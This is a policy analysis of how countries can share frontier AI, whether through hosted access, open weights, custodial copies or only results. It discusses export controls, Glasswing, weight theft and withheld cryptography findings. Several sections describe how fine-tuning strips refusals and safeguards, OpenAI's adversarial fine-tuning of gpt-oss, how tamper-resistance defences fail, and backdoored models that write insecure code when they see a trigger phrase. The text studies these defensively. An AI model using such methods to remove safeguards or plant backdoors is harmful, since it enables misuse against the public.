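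On 6 June, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Indian government agencies and private firms had secured access through Glasswing. The American order came six days later. On 3 July, after the controls had ended, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said that India was still talking to the Americans about joining Glasswing. It is unclear whether the order had ended the agencies' access or they had never started using the model.

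In the meantime, CERT-In, India's national agency for responding to cyber attacks, set up a "war room" where staff used other AI models to test code, find flaws and repair them. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that Krishnan described the work as a dry run for Mythos, and it puts the substitutes at 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, Prokerala had reported the same figure from Krishnan, but as the share of the testing that existing models could do.

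The second version is easier to interpret, because there is no obvious unit for measuring one model's ability as 65% of another's. If weaker models can do two-thirds of the testing, India could repair many flaws without anyone's permission, and those are the flaws that the most attackers could find. But the remaining third may include flaws that only a model like Mythos can find, and an attacker who gets such a model first will be the only one who knows about them.

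CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos by early November, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). The agency is starting with small datasets in an isolated environment. Officials said the process would be slow because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Their caution is reasonable because the tests could reveal weaknesses in India's systems to a foreign company.

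More than six months had passed since the talks began. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The first of these could therefore arrive in December 2026, leaving CERT-In about a month to find and fix what its substitutes had missed. Vetted access is most useful to defenders while attackers have nothing comparable, so slow approval removes much of the benefit. A provider could shorten the wait by vetting one agency in each country before it has a new model to offer.

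### What has changed since July

The June licence requirement is no longer in force, but the government has not settled whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The November rule described earlier is the main change in the regulations, but despite its name it does not answer this question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's subject as remote access to advanced chips and servers, and uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI.

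The November rule also takes a more conventional legal approach than the June letter. Morrison Foerster explain that it is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. In June, the Commerce Department had treated each foreigner's use of the model as an export. A ministry in Nairobi that pays for a Claude account is therefore outside the main terms of the November rule, but another letter could still cut it off.

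Letters of this kind go to a single company and take effect at once. HSF Kramer expects BIS to keep using them for new models and warns that they make the requirements more volatile. The government has also restricted access just by asking. In late June, it asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners, its first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and called the limit a short-term step. IPPR reports that the US has also asked laboratories to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

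The November rule at least has a published threshold, a compliance deadline and a comment period, which a foreign government can plan around. But that government may not hear about a private request to an AI company until a model it was expecting doesn't arrive.

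## Handing over model weights

A government that runs a model on its own machines can keep using it even if the US Commerce Department orders the developer to cut off access. Neither the developer nor the developer's government can end that access or see how the model is used, and the same is true for anyone else who gets a copy. A provider can publish the weights for everyone to download or place a custodial copy with a chosen institute, which is safer only as long as nobody steals the copy.

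### Why nobody can take weights back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Its downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, later exceeded three million a month. If a tester had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have taken the file down, but every existing copy would have kept working.

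Monitoring fails too, because users' requests never leave their own machines. Download counts do not show how many people run a model or what they use it for. Researchers have tried to trace models by hiding a signature, or watermark, in their behaviour or weights, and by testing statistically whether one model descends from another. Ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable, and working out how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. At best, these methods can help an investigator identify the model a criminal used.

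Several developers publish separate filter programs along with their weights. A company building a public chatbot has good reason to install them, because they protect it against its customers. But whoever runs the model can leave the filters out, so they don't stop that operator from misusing it.

Fine-tuning easily removes trained refusals because refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may also weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

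### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers usually test whether the released version of a model refuses dangerous requests. These tests show little about what an attacker could do after altering the weights, so before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make the model through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of no other developer of a frontier open-weight model that has reported doing this before a release.

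In their tests, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a few million dollars' worth of computing time. These resources were enough to do a lot of further training but not to build such a model from scratch, which had taken 2.1 million chip-hours.

The researchers used reinforcement learning. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

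#### Biology

Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raises scores on tests of dangerous biology. The training data included public sets of biology questions and private ones that OpenAI had built with specialists. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

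They compared the result with a version of o3 that could browse the web and did not refuse requests, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds human experts' scores on the two laboratory tests.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | o3 | Best other open model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | 71.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% (Qwen3 Thinking) | About 20% |
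| ProtocolQA, on errors in published laboratory procedures | 28.2% | 39.2% | 23.8% (DeepSeek R1) | 42% (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 25.7% | 32.2% | 18.4% (DeepSeek R1) | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a fourth test, which covered practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

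Removing the model's refusals, the simplest step, produced most of the increase. The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored 62.5% once the refusals were removed, and that the browser and biology training added only nine points. On the two laboratory tests, the entire attack added less than three points. An attacker with far less money than OpenAI assumed could therefore have achieved most of the increase.

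#### Hacking

The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a message to find a hidden piece of text. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges that it had not seen in training, and its gain over the released model was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues also tried it on five simulated computer networks, which no model broke into without help.

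The training probably helped so little because the released model had never refused these tasks. It failed for more general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders of a live network, but someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software can make that many without being noticed.

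#### What the tests supported

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after the attack. Wallace and colleagues also judged that the model would add only a little to what existing open models could do. These findings contributed to the decision to publish it.

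The second judgement is fairly safe because the comparison was biased against gpt-oss. Nobody had fine-tuned the other open models or given them the same tools, so their real worst case was higher than the table shows. The estimate for gpt-oss itself may also be too low, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and Wallace and colleagues did not try training it on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Better tools will keep appearing after release, and they will work on the published copy.

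METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including nearly all of the six that METR considered most urgent. It only partly addressed the request to publish the criteria for a High rating, saying it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but not revealing them. o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so the conclusion depended heavily on ProtocolQA, and without the threshold outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to a High rating.

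METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review left out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

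OpenAI's tests are reasonable evidence that publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 added little danger. However, a national laboratory with decades of unpublished experiments may be able to teach the model things that OpenAI could not. For anyone deciding whether to share weights with another country, this is the largest gap in the tests. For a newer model, a provider should repeat the attack and assume the data and budget of the best-equipped organisation likely to obtain the weights.

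### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Since fine-tuning can undo refusals so easily, a developer may prefer that the model never learn the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering documents out of the training data. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look.
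2. A small language model read the rest and judged whether each was really about the unwanted subject or only about ordinary biology.

Because the first stage is a simple word search, the whole process used less than 1% of the computing power required to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, some with filtering and some without, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

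O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on topics close to the dangerous material. Models can easily raise their scores on such tests without knowing the material. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer is right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which a model had to assess each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

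The filtered models also largely resisted attempts to teach them the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of it for up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjusting the weights. Other protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

#### What filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer. An AI agent with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. However, a novice may not know what to search for or how to combine the results.

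This weakness could be useful in a hosted service. The provider could train one filtered model for everybody and give only trusted biologists access to a database of the missing material. With published weights, anyone who has the documents can supply them to the model.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies. In other experiments, removing offensive text from the training data did not reliably produce a model that was hard to make offensive. It is also unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws would probably be worse at writing secure software.

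This method, like Fable 5's broad biology filter, would make a model much less useful to a laboratory developing a vaccine. A provider could publish a filtered model for general use and offer the unfiltered one only as a hosted service, but biologists would then depend on the provider again.

#### The contrary result from gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It removed documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. It did not reduce the biology data for its closed model o4-mini in this way. Wallace and colleagues found that the two models did about equally well on biology after both had their refusals removed, though gpt-oss should have done worse if the reduction had worked.

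The two results conflict less than they appear to. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of the unwanted text, and a large model can learn a great deal if half of it remains. They also compared models that differed only in their data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect of filtering. But gpt-oss is far more capable than the small models in *Deep Ignorance* and was trained on trillions of tokens. The small models could not hold a conversation, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once an unfiltered one could answer half of the standard questions. A stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology in its training data.

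Filtering is promising but still unproven in frontier models. A developer's claim to have filtered its data means little unless the developer also reports how much it removed and how well the model then withstood attacks. Casper and colleagues complain that this information is often missing.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. One method, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal calculations, while it processes ordinary text as before. They can also train the model against simulated attacks or try to make it unlearn particular facts.

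These defences do not last long. Casper and colleagues report that even the best fail after several hundred steps of hostile training by other researchers, whereas developers often report that their own defences survive thousands of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, so an honest user could remove it by accident.

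Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information in a document they were given, which filtering could not do. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined the two, and the combination resisted more kinds of attack than either alone. It still failed when they both fine-tuned the model and gave it the document. They also tried training models on false biology, but this did not work and often increased the filtered models' knowledge.

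The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, at 10,000 steps, took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting a chip. An attack of 300 steps on the same model would cost about $3. Making a model withstand 10,000 steps instead of 300 therefore adds less than $100 to the attacker's computing bill, though the bill would be higher for a larger model.

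Good training data is a more serious obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless test questions and documents that had cost over $200,000 to produce, and they think a collection of dangerous material would be harder to put together. This would stop most amateurs, but not a state laboratory that already has the material in its archives. Filtering therefore protects much better against the public than against the institutions most likely to receive a model under an international agreement.

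Few developers report using any of these protections. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded open-weight model from each of ten organisations in 2025:

| Safeguard | Developers reporting it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Testing the model after hostile fine-tuning | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
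| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies traceable | 0 |

Some developers may have done more than they documented, but a government that plans to rely on one of these models can judge it only by its documentation unless it runs its own tests.

### How far open models are behind closed ones

The further an open-weight model is behind the best closed ones, the less an attacker gains from it and the more time defenders have had to prepare. For hacking, that time has become shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. Its 2026 assessment puts them 4 to 7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed ones on individual hacking tasks and in simulated networks,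 and were much cheaper to run. Mozilla estimates a gap of just over four months, at the lower end of AISI's 2026 range.

Longer estimates are still in circulation. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, but their sources date from 2024 and 2025.

An average lag does not reliably predict how long open models will take to match a particular leap. AISI's comparison covers frontier progress up to February 2026, and AISI says it does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November. A developer may need longer to match a sudden leap than to keep up with steady improvement. A defender should still plan for the short end of the range, because preparing too early does much less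 harm than preparing too late.

The lag also affects how much harm a provider does by publishing. If it publishes its best model the day training finishes, defenders lose the whole 4 to 7 months they would otherwise have had.

### The case for publishing weights

Independent research is the best-supported benefit of sharing weights. Someone with hosted access can only send questions and read answers, and the provider may change the model halfway through an experiment. With the weights, a researcher can examine the model's internal calculations, repeat a test years later, or test what happens when someone tampers with the model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Work on tamper resistance also depends on access to weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models for others to study.

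Recipients also gain control over what the model does. On a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 85.9% in Spanish but only 62.4% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. A company in California has little commercial reason to close that gap, but a Nigerian university with the weights can fine-tune the model on Yoruba texts without asking permission. OpenAI makes a similar point about health care, where patients' privacy or the price of a hosted service can rule out sending questions abroad. Gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on realistic conversations about health, and a compressed copy fits on a single chip.

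The economic evidence is thinner. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they acknowledge that there are few studies of open-weight models specifically. Unlike ordinary open-source software, which comes with code that anyone can read and rebuild, most open-weight models come without the data needed to recreate them.

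Supporters of open release also argue that it prevents a few companies or governments from controlling an important technology. Casper and colleagues think that keeping some models closed could indeed concentrate a great deal of power. Once weights are published, nobody can cut off existing users, but publishing them doesn't spread the ability to build the next model. A country that relies on downloads still depends on a handful of companies in the United States and China continuing to publish, and has no say in whether they do.

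### Releasing a model in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer make a model more open in steps, taking each step only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage its risks. They reject a general rule for or against publication. Casper and colleagues describe how a stepwise release could work. A developer might begin with hosted access, then let selected researchers fine-tune the hosted model, and finally publish the weights.

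The middle stage is especially informative because the developer can see what people try to turn the model into while it can still stop them. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this stage as a rehearsal would not want to block suspicious training data, since the purpose is to see what misuse would look like after publication. Allowing such data makes sense only with a small group of known users, and only if the developer keeps the altered models on its own machines.

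The more technical compromises are further from being practical. A developer could keep some layers of the network on its own servers and give users the rest. But users would have to exchange data with the server for every token, which would make the model slow. Researchers have also reconstructed small hidden parts. Alternatively, a developer could give users an encrypted model that can calculate without being decrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

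Tiered release has two weaknesses. The first, which Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, is that there is no common standard, so one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The second is that tests of "demonstrated safety" only show what attackers can do with today's methods, and published weights will still be available when someone invents better ones. A developer therefore has to leave a margin between what the model can do today and what would be unacceptable.

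Even so, a fixed delay seems worth having. A provider could keep each new model hosted for six months, then publish it if the tests and the record of misuse are reassuring. Recipients would wait about as long as open models now take to catch up anyway, and could use the hosted version in the meantime. Defenders would have six months to use the model to find and repair flaws while attackers could use it only under supervision. If a competitor published an equally capable model in the third month, the delay would do little good or harm.

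### The US House report on Chinese models

American companies now receive foreign weights too. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on US use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They consider the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to build more open models of its own.

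The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it runs the weights on its own machines, its data does not have to go to China and the Chinese developer cannot switch the model off. In both respects, the company is safer than a foreign customer of an American hosted service. But someone in the chain of developers and distributors could have trained the model to misbehave in rare circumstances, for instance by writing insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Such hidden behaviours, called backdoors, are hard to find because testers do not know which phrase to try. Casper and colleagues note that the risk grows as a model passes through more hands.

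A ban in power stations and defence contracts is therefore a reasonable precaution if usable alternatives exist. It would do nothing about misuse by criminals, who could still download the same models. The warning about removal applies in every country. A ministry that builds its services on a downloaded model can keep that version for ever, but it will want improvements, which may come only from one supplier.

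### Custodial copies

A custodial copy is meant to give a country the independence that comes with holding the weights without releasing the model to the whole world. The provider can ask for usage records and inspections, but it has no technical means of ending the custodian's access if the custodian stops cooperating. The custodian can also remove the model's refusals as easily as anyone else with the weights, so the provider should choose one it would trust with an altered version of the model.

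The custodian also has to keep thieves out. The research institute RAND set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after identifying 38 different ways in which someone might steal a model. Each level should defeat a more capable attacker than the one before:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | A few days and $1,000 |
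| 2 | A professional hacker | A few weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence service on a routine operation | A hundred experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | A leading intelligence service on a top-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years and $1 billion |

An ordinary university network might reach the first or second level. A frontier model that most countries cannot buy is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so a custodian should aim for at least the fourth. RAND expected the fifth to require help from national security agencies, which many recipient countries could not provide. These levels assume that the attacker comes from outside the institution or acts against its wishes. Even the fifth level would not protect the model from the custodian's own government, which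 can order the institution to hand it over.

#### The arithmetic of theft

Suppose that a provider places copies at 20 sites, and that each has a 1% chance a year of losing its copy. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each of 20 sites has a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 63%. To bring the yearly chance for all 20 sites together down to 1%, each site would have to reduce its own to about 1 in 2,000. The starting figure of 1% per site is an assumption, because nobody has enough experience of guarding frontier weights to measure it.

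In the toy case, a 1% chance that a thief publishes the file gave 0.9 expected successful misusers. An 18% chance gives about 16 a year, compared with 0.05 for the hosted model. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, because publishing it would give rivals the same advantage. If only one theft in ten led to publication, the expected number would fall to about 1.6 a year, but a hostile state would also have an unmonitored copy.

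The sites are unlikely to be equally secure, and attackers will look for the weakest. If 19 sites each have a yearly risk of only 0.1% and the twentieth has a risk of 10%, the yearly chance of at least one theft is still almost 12%, nearly all of it from that one site. A provider would gain more from refusing one badly protected custodian than from improving all the others. Using fewer sites also lowers the risk. If the 20 countries shared four regional copies, each with a 1% risk, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 4%. But sixteen countries would then have to rely on a neighbour, which some may find no better than relying on the United States.

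Custodians can also make the weights harder to steal. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. Limiting all the site's outgoing traffic to one megabit a second would increase that to three months. The limited connection could still serve about 600 users at once, at 50 tokens a second each, because the model's answers are only text. The limit does not stop an insider from copying the weights to a hard drive, so the site also has to control physical access to the machines. Locking the weights to trusted hardware might stop a stolen copy from running elsewhere, but Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether this can work on a useful scale.

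A stolen model does extra harm only until an equally capable open-weight model is available, which currently takes 4 to 7 months. The custodian's benefit from holding a copy ends at the same point, because it could then download the open-weight model without needing a vault or an agreement. A custodial copy is therefore most valuable during the months when its theft would be most dangerous. A provider could reduce the danger by offering only hosted access for the first few months and delivering the copy afterwards, but the recipient could then be cut off while it had no good substitute.

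## Sharing only results and finished products

A country that cannot secure a frontier model's weights can still benefit from the model if someone else runs it and shares what it produces, such as a software patch, a proof or a forecast. Of the four modes of sharing, this one usually adds the least risk of misuse, because recipients cannot ask the model anything new. The exceptions are results that are dangerous in themselves, such as a way to break encryption. The holder has to catch these before release, because it cannot recall results once they are published, just as it cannot recall published weights.

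### Why recipients can do so little harm

If the holder of a model shares only a repaired version of a hospital's booking software, the recipient can't use the model itself, which may also be able to attack a power station. With a hosted model, someone who wants to misuse it can try one request after another until the filters miss one.

The holder also has far less to check. Suppose 10,000 users of a hosted model each send ten requests a day. Spending one minute on each request would occupy about 340 full-time staff, so providers rely on automatic filters. If the holder instead releases 500 results a year, two or three full-time specialists are enough to give each result a full working day of review.

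Some of this advantage disappears if recipients can commission results, because they could split a harmful project into several innocent-looking commissions. But each commission would take days, and someone who knows the field would read it.

Very large sets of results need a different check, because they can serve as training data. Researchers at Meta trained a protein-design model, ESM-IF1, partly on 12 million structures that they had predicted with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein, while ESM-IF1 can propose proteins to fit a given shape. Before publishing millions of results, a holder should therefore ask what a model trained on them could do, even if no single result is dangerous.

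### Software patches and flaw reports

The vetted members of Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview directly, while other users of their software receive only the repairs. By 22 May 2026 the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Anyone who updated Firefox got these repairs without an account and without learning what the flaws were.

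Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its figures show where the work gets stuck:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to the software's maintainers | 530 |
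| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Only one in seven of the 530 had a patch. Anthropic expected more to follow, since many of the reports were recent, and it may have missed unannounced repairs. But the low share also reflects a shortage of people. A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing members now also use the model to write patches, which should help where the members own the code.

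A patch protects everyone who installs it, but a report of an unpatched flaw can be used to attack the software's users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine to customers. In May, Anthropic was still withholding its technical analysis, although a patch already existed.

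The holder accumulates dangerous reports until maintainers catch up on patches. Besides the 455 reported flaws with no known patch, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. A thief who copied both lists would have learned of nearly 1,300 serious flaws in widely used software without access to the model. Sharing only results therefore still requires good security, though each flaw becomes less dangerous as users install its patch.

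Patches carry a smaller risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. By convention, whoever found the flaw publishes the details around 45 days after the patch. If a hospital installs updates once every 90 days, it will install about half of its patches more than 45 days after their release, and attackers can read about those flaws before the hospital has fixed them. A donor may help such a hospital more by paying for faster updates than by finding more flaws.

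A government might ask for the flaw reports as its share of the results. The holder should hand over only reports on software that the government maintains. The government cannot write the official patch for any other program, and its intelligence service could use a report on it to break into other people's systems.

### Protein structures

When a model's results are published in a large open database, other people can use them for purposes the model's owner never considered, and without its approval. In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, and by 2022 it held more than 200 million. Biologists could look up a structure that might otherwise have taken months of laboratory work to determine. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the company Insilico Medicine used the database to develop a potential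 drug for liver cancer, according to *Role of AI in empowering and redefining the oncology care landscape*.

But even 200 million entries leave out a great deal. The early releases did not cover viral proteins, so the laboratory that wanted a protein to attach to a virus would have found no entry for its target. The database also would not have helped with the next step, predicting how two molecules fit together. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in 2024, makes these predictions. No database could hold them all, because pairing 200 million proteins with a million possible drug molecules gives 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

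DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 as a free website for non-commercial research, with a daily limit and a short list of small molecules to choose from. Scientists objected that they could not properly test the published claims without the code. Six months later, DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights. By then, other groups were publishing similar open models, so the restrictions could have delayed a determined user by only months.

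The database is weak evidence about the safety of sharing results alone, because DeepMind had also published AlphaFold 2's weights. Comparing the database with the later model is more useful for judging what recipients lose when they cannot ask new questions. Drug designers and people who want to make weapons are often interested in molecules that nobody has catalogued, so the later model offers more to both.

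### Results that are dangerous in themselves

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which researchers made a drug-design tool favour toxic molecules. In under six hours, the tool generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested the molecules, so the experiment did not show that the new ones would work.

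Urbina and colleagues published the warning but withheld the operational detail, including the list of molecules. Other developers did not need the list to act on the warning and check their own tools, but it was the only part that someone with a laboratory and bad intentions would have wanted.

#### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

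Anthropic has published other attacks in more detail. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published an attack on some of the newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. That attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions", according to Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). The companies seem to withhold a result when it threatens systems that people rely on now.

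Organisations can protect themselves against the secret weaknesses, without knowing what they are, by switching to post-quantum cryptography. These methods, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics that does not have the weaknesses. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing but could not share the details. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common older methods, is affected.

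That advice helps defenders, but rivals can also use it to guess where to look. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could probably do the same. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026) reports security expert Christopher Soghoian's argument that nobody can monopolise a mathematical discovery, and an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the warning. If the estimate is right, others may discover the weaknesses before even these two companies have finished, and most hospitals and ministries will take longer. Someone could also steal the findings. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that both companies remain vulnerable to state hackers.

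A delay of a few months is still useful if organisations use it to switch to new encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already recording messages to decrypt later, and a delay cannot protect those messages.

The partial disclosure caused confusion too. On the day it called for urgent upgrades, the NSA said in a second statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Governments that had not been briefed had to rely on the word of those that had.

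Withholding a result is a much smaller step than stopping the research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries will continue theirs. A short pause to improve security seems reasonable, but during a long one defenders would stop learning about weaknesses that others may be finding.

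### A check before release

Any agreement to share results needs a written procedure for deciding which ones to release. The American arrangements are a poor model because so much of them is secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei thinks the government is being sensible and proactive, but compares the reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA is now considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be binding or who would enforce it.

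The team that produced a result should not decide whether to release it, and neither should an agency that would gain from keeping it secret. The NSA, for example, is a spy agency and could want to withhold an attack for longer than defenders need. But it has expertise that hardly anyone else has, so it should advise the reviewers without having the final vote. The review panel should include a specialist in the field and someone chosen by the recipient.

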